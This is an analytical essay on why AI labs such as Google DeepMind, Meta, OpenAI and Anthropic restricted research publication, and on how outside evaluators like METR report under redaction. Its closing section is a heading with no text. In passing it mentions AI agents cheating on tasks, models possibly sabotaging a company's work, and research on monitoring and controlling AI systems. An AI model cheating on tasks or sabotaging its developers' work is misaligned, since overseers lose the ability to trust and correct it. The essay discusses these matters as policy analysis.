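Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, he told his researchers to publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to two people who knew about the meeting and spoke to the Washington Post for *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023).

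Google merged Dean's group with DeepMind in April 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had restricted publication further, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

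Meta stayed open longer. Its Llama models, which anyone could download, had been the best-known open family since 2023. In autumn 2025 it began requiring an extra review before its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) could publish. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, and withheld its architecture and code, according to Quartz (2026).

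### Was it safety or competition?

Sutskever's ranking is good evidence that competition mattered more in 2023. Safety was the more flattering reason, and he still put it second.

The rules themselves also suggest that competition is a motive. A lab worried about misuse would withhold whatever helps someone do harm for as long as the danger lasts. Google's 2023 rule lifted the restriction once Google had a product, and DeepMind's embargo ends after six months. Launching a product or waiting six months reduces what a rival gains from the paper but doesn't make the method safer, although a delay can give people time to prepare defences.

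The Financial Times also found that DeepMind was reluctant to publish work that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. Withholding such work protects the product but deprives outsiders of information they might need to use it safely. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a simple wish to beat OpenAI doesn't explain.

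Labs also keep some safety methods secret. They have published little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's values and manner, although OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected sharing safety research to become more important. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

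Copyright may have been another motive. OpenAI and its competitors trained on text from the web, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators when GPT-4 came out. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept its data private for the same reason as its parameter count, because "training data is technology". He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in that data.

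The safety motive was still real at the start. OpenAI wrote the Charter and withheld GPT-2 before it had a product to sell, so in 2019 it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the risk. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also sincerely regard staying ahead of them as a safety measure. Almost any trade secret then counts as a precaution, which makes the two motives hard to separate inside a company. But the commercial stakes changed abruptly when ChatGPT succeeded, and Google's publication rules changed three months later. I think both companies would have restricted their papers in about the same way even if nobody there had worried about dangerous AI.

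### How do secrets get out?

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was an early test of secrecy. Six months after announcing the model, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. By the time OpenAI released the full version, other developers had released larger models. Withholding the weights and code delayed replication by only a few months, because the paper had already explained the method and the computation was affordable. Several of the groups chose not to release their copies, so the public waited longer than the researchers did.

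OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret for longer. Rumours of a project called Q* were circulating in November 2023, ten months before the company announced o1, but they had little visible effect. After the announcement, strong rivals needed roughly two to four months to produce models of their own. Everyone could see from o1's success on hard mathematics problems that the approach worked and where to look.

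A company can keep a method secret fairly well until it sells a product made with it, but selling such products is the main reason to have the method. In 1939 and 1940, Leo Szilard urged physicists to hide their fission results from Germany. They did not have this problem because they were not selling anything based on those results.

In the earlier hypothetical case, publication gave rivals a method three months sooner than the six months they would have needed to find it themselves. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's removes that gain. If rivals would have needed two years to find the method, the embargo cuts their gain from 21 months to 15. Such an embargo therefore protects ordinary improvements well, but it only delays the loss of a lab's advantage from a discovery as important as the transformer.

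Staff also take secrets with them when they change jobs, and publication embargoes don't prevent this. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki found that 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

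| Company | Hires for each departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 |

A low ratio suggests that knowledge is leaving, but it doesn't measure how fast. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it has hired so quickly, and a company that hires slowly and loses few people could have a ratio as low as DeepMind's. Which people leave also matters more than how many. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer and a co-leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move.

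DeepMind has tried to slow such moves with contracts. Some senior researchers must take up to a year of paid leave before they can join a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google said it used these clauses selectively and that they matched market standards. A year is long enough for most secrets to lose their value. But such clauses are legal in Britain only if they are reasonable, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them. Some British employees were considering moving there to escape theirs.

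There is little public evidence of theft, and that may not change, since competent spies leave few traces. In the essay series Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, mentions the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. He also describes thousands of employees with access to important secrets, hardly any background checks, and people talking too freely at San Francisco parties. This part of his account is believable. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and disagrees with him about the value of the secrets, writes that company researchers occasionally tell him what seems to be important proprietary information.

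A rival can get some of the benefit of a lab's secret training methods through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the lab's stronger one. The rival doesn't have to learn the methods, spy on the lab or hire its staff.

### Two estimates of what the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets more urgent to protect than model weights. By his estimate, algorithmic efficiency was improving about threefold a year, with further gains from post-training. Until about 2022 the leading labs published most of this progress, which is why so many companies had fairly good models. Once they stopped, he expected a few American labs to pull far ahead, with an advantage equal to 10 or even 100 times as much computation, unless the secrets leaked. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he thought might raise China's computing costs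 threefold.

At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. The estimate therefore holds only if rivals make little of this progress on their own for years.

In 2026, Shlegeris estimated that he would be indifferent between access to one AI company's private information and access to all the semi-public information, including rumours, that would exist about 2.5 months later. The company employees he asked gave similar answers. He ranks algorithms and architecture as the least important part of what insiders know, behind how companies align their models and what their newest models can do. He thinks the companies have little "secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models are not far behind despite less computation and worse data.

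The formula used earlier puts the two estimates in the same units. At tenfold annual growth in effective compute, a lead of t years is worth a multiplier of 10^t:

- Shlegeris: 10^(2.5/12) ≈ 1.6
- Aschenbrenner: 10 to 100, or a lead of one to two years

The comparison is rough because Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI safer, while a rival company would value a recipe he has no use for. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the developer-specific advantage for OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4.5, comes to a multiplier of about 2.4 over Meta's early models.

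So far the evidence favours the smaller figure. Aschenbrenner correctly expected the next breakthrough to come from something like reinforcement learning, and OpenAI announced o1 a few months after he wrote. But DeepSeek had already published the algorithm it would later use for R1 in a February 2024 paper, before his essays came out, and there is no sign that it needed to steal anything. The best open models have since stayed a few months behind the closed ones, and Moonshot AI matched GPT-5 within six months using perhaps an eleventh of the computation. That would have been very hard if OpenAI had also had secret methods worth another factor of ten.

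Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because secrets leaked, since his forecast of a widening gap made an exception for leaks. That's a fair reply, but it makes the forecast hard to test, and the documented ways followers caught up are mostly rediscovery, published work and distillation.

Distillation also weakens Shlegeris's argument, as he acknowledges. If an open model learned from a closed one's answers, its score is weak evidence of how good its maker's own methods are. He doesn't think the secret mixtures of training data are very important, but Patel and Han concluded from their experiment that most pretraining progress came from better data. The leading labs behave as though they have something valuable to hide, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

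The two men could both be right about different periods. Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to grow greatly once AI systems do much of the research, because a company that is clearly ahead can then use its best model privately and delay selling it. Rivals would not see the product launch from which they usually learn what is possible. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be an early case, since outsiders learned its size months after it began and still don't know its cause. But Anthropic's similar curve makes a lasting OpenAI secret less likely.

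### What secrecy costs in recruitment

Scientists build their careers on published papers. The Washington Post found that many had joined Google on the understanding that they could keep taking part in their field, and that some left over the 2023 restrictions. Others worried that competitors would publish the same discoveries while they waited for approval.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with its stricter publication rules. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. The AlphaFold 2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

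But secrecy is probably a minor cause. Current and former employees also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock-market listings, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. OpenAI and Anthropic publish very little about how they train their models, and researchers still join them in large numbers. Meta had trouble keeping people even when it was open. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper left within months of its publication.

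Secrecy seems to drive researchers away mainly from labs that change their rules after people have joined. At Meta, Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013 and was its chief scientist, talked with colleagues about possibly quitting because of the new review, and in November 2025 he announced that he would leave. He wanted to build a company around a different kind of AI, so the review was at most one of his reasons. Such departures also weaken secrecy, because researchers take with them whatever the lab would not let them publish.

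### Who still publishes in 2026?

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI still describe their algorithms in some detail. They have less to lose by publishing than the leading labs, which may already know much of what is in the reports, and they gain users, recruits and a reputation abroad. They learn from one another's reports, as the spread of Muon showed, but keep most of their training data and code private. Universities and nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI publish more completely because producing research is their main purpose.

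American companies have moved back towards openness mainly by releasing weights. Fortune (2025) reported that after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing. OpenAI then planned an open-weight model. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought the plan showed that value was moving from models to the systems customers build with them.

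Meta partly reversed its retreat from open models in August 2026. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to Chinese open models. Companies also tend to release more weights when they are behind. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that this was part of Meta's motive, since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and it needed to regain momentum.

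The leading closed labs still publish safety research, and since November 2026 they have also published their pretraining loss curves. Google DeepMind still publishes under its embargo. A developer looking for a current recipe for training a large model will learn more from Chinese labs' reports than from anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published since 2023.

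## Does open publication of AI methods make AI safer?

Labs that keep their methods secret say they do so partly for safety, and people who want them to publish often cite safety too. The two sides tend to have different dangers in mind: people using AI to do harm, systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend and escaping their control, or a few companies gaining too much power. Publishing a paper can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another.

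In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately examined openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. The long-term effects were harder to judge, partly because they depend on whose interests count. People alive today gain if powerful AI arrives soon, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a long delay to avoid a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on both views. He worried more about openness in science and source code, which include most published training methods, because it could leave competitors so close together that any who slowed down for safety would fall behind.

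### Can outsiders find the flaws?

Publication has let outsiders find mistakes in labs' methods. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on model size, and other researchers then found errors in DeepMind's formula. But those mistakes wasted computation and did not make any model dangerous. To find out whether a model deceives its users, researchers mostly need access to the model, more than a paper on how it was trained.

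In 2026 one researcher collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge how much each one's main result depended on the most capable models of its time. The model could score 477 of them.

| What the main result needed | All 477 | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No model at all, or only smaller or older ones | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the effect | 32.9% | 47.9% |
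| A model at the frontier | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Among papers that named the models they used, nine in ten used at least one with downloadable weights. Outside safety researchers therefore rely much more on published weights than on knowing how the newest closed model was trained. But the analysis can't count research that was never done because the training process was secret.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of such a gap. Cotra works at METR, which sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta a questionnaire for a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. Every question had to have an obvious link to that risk, so METR couldn't ask the companies to describe their training in detail. It could look for problems it already suspected but had little chance of finding others. Cotra adds that full knowledge of training would make it much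 harder for a company to hide loyalties to itself in systems that governments and armies may use.

The best objection is that a company can give researchers this knowledge without giving it to everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about model weights. It argues that developers of very capable models could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deep access, without taking a step that nobody can undo. Publishing a training method is just as permanent. The weakness of selective access is that the company chooses which researchers get it.

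### Do safety techniques spread better in the open?

AI companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately with competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Researchers at these companies have told her that they read rivals' papers, risk reports and system cards (which describe how a company tested a model) to see how others handle practical problems such as monitoring. These documents usually lack the detail needed to copy a technique.

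Keeping safety techniques secret has a clear downside. If one lab learns how to stop its agents from cheating on tasks and tells nobody, every other lab's agents will keep cheating until those labs solve the problem too. Anyone who wants the whole industry to be safe should want labs to publish their safety methods in full, including the attempts that failed.

A safety technique can also make a better product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A method for making a model follow instructions therefore falls on both sides of Bostrom's division between safety measures and science. Other techniques fall more clearly on one side. A rival would learn almost nothing about building a stronger AI agent from a program that flags an agent's suspicious actions, though the program might make the rival more willing to sell such an agent. The rival would learn a great deal from a better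 way of rewarding good reasoning, whatever its inventors wanted it for.

### Does openness spread power, or tighten the race?

Many people worry less about misuse than about a few companies controlling AI. In a collection of statements for and against open models from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Yann LeCun argues that the "short-term societal dangers of proprietary AI systems" are considerably greater than those of any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna reported that researchers in her field disagreed about openness. She thought many people were justifiably afraid of leaving a small group to build a human-level AI and choose its values.

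LeCun was defending open models, and his argument is weaker for published methods. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model, but only developers with enough chips can train with a published method, and publishing it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in chips. Published methods did help DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with much richer American companies. That is a gain for anyone who fears a monopoly, but the group of companies able to compete is still small.

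Open publication also worries people who fear an AI race. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a careful Dr. Good, whose team discovers how to build superintelligence but holds off until it has done the safety work. If the team puts its findings online, a Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence at once. The essay concludes that openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon that happens.

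In practice, Dr. Amoral needs a very large supercomputer and some months of engineering. Even ByteDance and Tsinghua University took about two months to match a DeepSeek result from DeepSeek's description of it. The careless actor is therefore one of perhaps a dozen or two well-funded developers. That makes a reckless launch less likely, but these developers are also the ones racing each other. Bostrom worried mainly that competitors trying to be first might accept higher risks to go faster.

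A leading lab can pause without falling behind for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose the lead is four months, the average by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026. Suppose also that the leader publishes a method it already uses that doubles efficiency. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the method moves a rival forward by 3.6 months. Once the rival has it working, the leader can pause for less than two weeks without falling behind. That limit lasts until the rival would have found the method alone. If the leader never intended to pause, publishing doesn't reduce safety in this way. The argument is therefore strongest for labs that sincerely plan to use their lead for caution, and outsiders can't easily tell which labs those are.

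### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, critics of the decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, and one of them pointed out that this delay is often only about a month. Another team, at the University of Washington, built a fake-news generator called Grover and published its code so that others could learn to detect such text.

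Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why disclosing software flaws is a poor analogy for publishing AI research. Disclosure works in software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own.

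Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners could fix the problem only by replacing the locks in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

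Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to patch. AI systems imitate people, so attackers can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. A program might detect fake speech, but someone would have to run it on private calls, pay for it and put up with false alarms. Detectors can also miss fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them.

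Publication helps attackers only if they could not have found the knowledge themselves but are able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range a "Goldilocks zone". Attackers in it can absorb the published work faster than they could rediscover it. A scientific insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed finding it, code helps weaker teams, and weights help people who can't pay for training. The defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to have found the insight anyway and so gain less from reading about it.

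"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. However, its examples are mostly systems with an obvious harmful use. An optimiser such as Muon improves a language model's general abilities, but a fraudster can't do anything with it directly. Attackers mostly benefit from general training methods indirectly, when a developer releases a stronger model. Defenders also learn little about defence from an optimiser. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more then depends on who can use the resulting models, and a paper influences that only through the developers who read it.

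Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. This is correct about one paper's effect, but it is self-defeating as a rule for deciding whether to publish. If three teams have the same method and each publishes because the other two would, the method becomes public even though all three might have preferred to withhold it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

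Their framework leaves out accidents, wars and the ordinary benefits of science. They mention that the same reasoning could cover a technology that does harm by mistake. The best defence then is to repair the technology, which its makers can do before they publish. Nobody yet knows how to repair misaligned AI, so the question becomes how much time researchers have to find a way.

### Does faster progress leave less time for safety?

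If a published method brings dangerous AI closer, safety researchers have less time to prepare. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much the publication also helps them. Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in T months, publication brings them δ months closer, and it speeds up safety research by a fraction s. Without the paper, researchers complete T months of work in time. With it, they complete

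(1 + s) × (T − δ)

months' worth. The paper leaves them better prepared only if

s > δ / (T − δ)

If T is 24 months and δ is one month, the paper has to speed up all safety research by 1/23, or about 4.3%. If T is only 12 months, the required speedup is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A paper on pretraining efficiency is unlikely to help safety researchers that much, but a detailed account of how to monitor AI agents might, and its δ is close to zero.

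The formula counts every month of safety work as equally useful, and AI companies dispute this. Anthropic has said it was founded largely because safety research has to happen on frontier systems, and Sam Altman has written that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. If they are right, early work on weak models is less useful, and faster progress sets safety back less than it seems to. Christiano's experience with debate fits this view, since most of the follow-up research did not go well even on GPT-3.

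The 2026 scores partly support the companies. Stronger models helped in about a third of the papers and almost half of the most-cited ones, but frontier models were essential for very few. Of 104 papers on interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, 86.5% needed only weak models or none. The share that needed frontier models was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems. Across the whole field, that share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, although the frontier advanced a lot in that time. Most safety researchers would have had plenty to do if the frontier had moved more slowly. However, the figures cover only the work people chose to do, and a language model did the scoring.

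### Should safety researchers keep their own work private?

Some safety researchers have applied the argument about time to their own work. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research internal unless it specifically decided to release a result, because it worried that a better understanding of how minds work could also help people build more powerful ones. In 2023 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, made a narrower proposal. He supported interpretability research but thought people should keep a finding to themselves if it could significantly advance the frontier.

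The usual reply is that safety researchers are too few to affect the pace of AI progress much. Suppose they write 2% of the papers that improve AI, and their papers help as much as anyone else's. If they stopped publishing, progress would slow by about 2%, or half a month over two years. They would also lose colleagues' criticism, new recruits and any influence over labs that might have used their work.

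The reply holds for typical papers but not for exceptional ones. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two ideas accounted for 88% of AI progress up to 2023. A small group can produce such an idea. A few people working on safety developed RLHF, and Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of its effect on timelines differed by a factor of about eight or more. The 2026 scores don't settle the question, because they measure how much safety research needs capable models, not how much it helps to make them.

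Soares's rule would allow nearly all interpretability papers to be published, so it would hold back much less research than MIRI's. But a researcher must recognise a dangerous result before publishing it, and Google's leaders did not see the transformer's value for years after the paper came out. A safety researcher without a large computing budget can't easily check how a finding would perform in a full-sized training run, so the rule would probably catch obvious shortcuts and miss some of the important ones.

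### What may outside evaluators publish?

Some companies now let outsiders examine information they don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't share everything. According to the company, some information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see much of this information and report their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share.

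Under this arrangement, the argument about secrecy becomes one about what evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" within days. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time.

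According to Stan's summary of the report, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new firms need its approval for their reports until those firms know its models better. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over entire reports but normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has cut a lot.

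METR worked under similar terms when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could cut any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

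Readers could see METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists could have contributed most by helping to interpret it.

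Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop AI from speeding up research further. Anthropic's reason is believable here. A government would want to know whether progress will keep accelerating, and a rival would pay well to learn what does and doesn't slow the leader's research. Someone who had dealt with the labs likewise told Reuters that the information they guard most closely can overlap with the evidence about a model's risk. Mowshowitz wished Anthropic had cut less, but accepted the cuts as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

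Reviews of other subjects have lost much less to redaction. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it saw both the public draft and the complete one, so it could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto it entirely, and Anthropic removed nothing. However, they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so Anthropic had less to worry about. The pattern still makes sense, because a rival learns little about how to build a better model from evidence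 of how one misbehaves, but can learn a lot from evidence about the speed of research.

### Which disclosures help oversight without teaching technique?

In some cases a company could have told the public more with almost no downside. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That number would not have helped a rival build anything, but it mattered for oversight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"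 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR's questionnaire asked whether any company used an architecture that lets a model think in a form people can't read, and all four said no. This was another disclosure that revealed little to rivals, and from it outsiders know that they can still learn something from a model's written reasoning. A "yes" from a company with an unusually good model would have revealed more, because rivals would have learned that the approach works.

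The table sorts disclosures by how useful they are to overseers and to rivals.

| Disclosure | Value to overseers | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's written reasoning is readable | High | Low, unless the answer is surprising |
| The measured pace of improvement | High | Low, though it may add urgency |
| Examples of misbehaviour and the tests that found them | High | Low, and mostly useful for its own safety |
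| How a lab monitors its AI agents | High | Some, since it makes agents easier to sell |
| How a lab divides computation between stages of training | Moderate | High |
| What limits the lab's research | High | High |
| Training data, objectives and settings | Moderate, and higher if something has gone wrong | Very high |

Only the last three rows involve a serious conflict, and even there a company's view of what is sensitive can change quickly. A month after the METR report, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve because OpenAI had published one. If the earlier redactions included figures like these, Anthropic published for competitive reasons what it had withheld from the public record on safety.

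Some people would remove the conflict by disclosing almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes this in *Plan A*, its recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture, but the weights would stay secret. Cotra likes the idea because outsiders, including experts at competing companies, could check directly whether a lab was following the rules. She also admits that it would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China.

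Under such a deal, a lab that learned a rival's method could not simply use it to race ahead, because the regulators could forbid the next step. Without a deal, a lab that published everything would give its methods to competitors that had promised nothing in return.

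## Do existing promises and laws on restraint cover research publication?

No deal like *Plan A* exists. Current restraints are company policies, voluntary pledges and a few laws, and nearly all of them concern how developers train models, use them internally or sell them. The best-known exception is a 2023 statement by Anthropic.

### Anthropic's 2023 statement

In "Core views on AI safety", published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined this as research that makes AI better at any sort of task, for example by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Its two other categories were alignment capabilities research, which develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science,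 which tests whether those methods work.

The company also promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, even when it published no paper about them. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Hardly any later document restricts publication for this reason, but the wording is loose. "Generally" allows exceptions, nobody outside the company could check them, and the sentence describes a practice that Anthropic could change without breaking a promise. The line between the first two kinds of research is also unclear. Anthropic put Constitutional AI, which replaces some human labels with AI feedback, in the second kind and had published it three months earlier. But in the same statement, Anthropic listed it among the early signs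 that AI was starting to speed up AI development.

Critics say that Anthropic's restraint lapsed. Some early supporters had understood its leaders to mean that they would not push the frontier forward with a release, though the 2023 statement contains no such promise. The complaints began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on the tests the company reported. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026), argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 doubts that the lead will be as long as a month, but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

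Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull the others more strongly towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy makes other companies race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices.

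The critics are right about releases. By late 2026 Anthropic's models were among the strongest on sale, which is hard to reconcile with its caution in 2022. But the company has mostly kept to its statement when publishing research. It has published little about how it trains its models, and it cut evidence from METR's report for fear of speeding up competitors. However, the part of the 2023 policy that survived also suits the business, because a company with valuable trade secrets would show the same restraint even if it had no concern about the pace of AI.

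### The companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Each company tests its models and adds protections when one reaches a threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

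All three companies treat the theft of model weights as a danger and promise stronger security as models improve. They do not treat publishing a training method as a similar danger in their frameworks. A company could therefore publish the method it used to train a model and still comply with its framework, even though it would fail its own standard if thieves took the model's weights.

Anthropic weakened its own framework in February 2026 by dropping its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Futurism quotes the company's reasoning that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is also an argument against publishing capabilities research. If the least careful developers set the pace, then a method that makes them faster does harm. A lab that refuses to pause for this reason should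 be just as reluctant to give them its techniques, but Anthropic did not write that into the policy.

The voluntary frameworks Anthropic has joined overlap considerably in what they require on safety, security and responsible development, as the company notes, and they also have similar omissions. One typical goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an automated system for finding ways around its models' safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which the company completed in October 2026.

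### Pledges and laws

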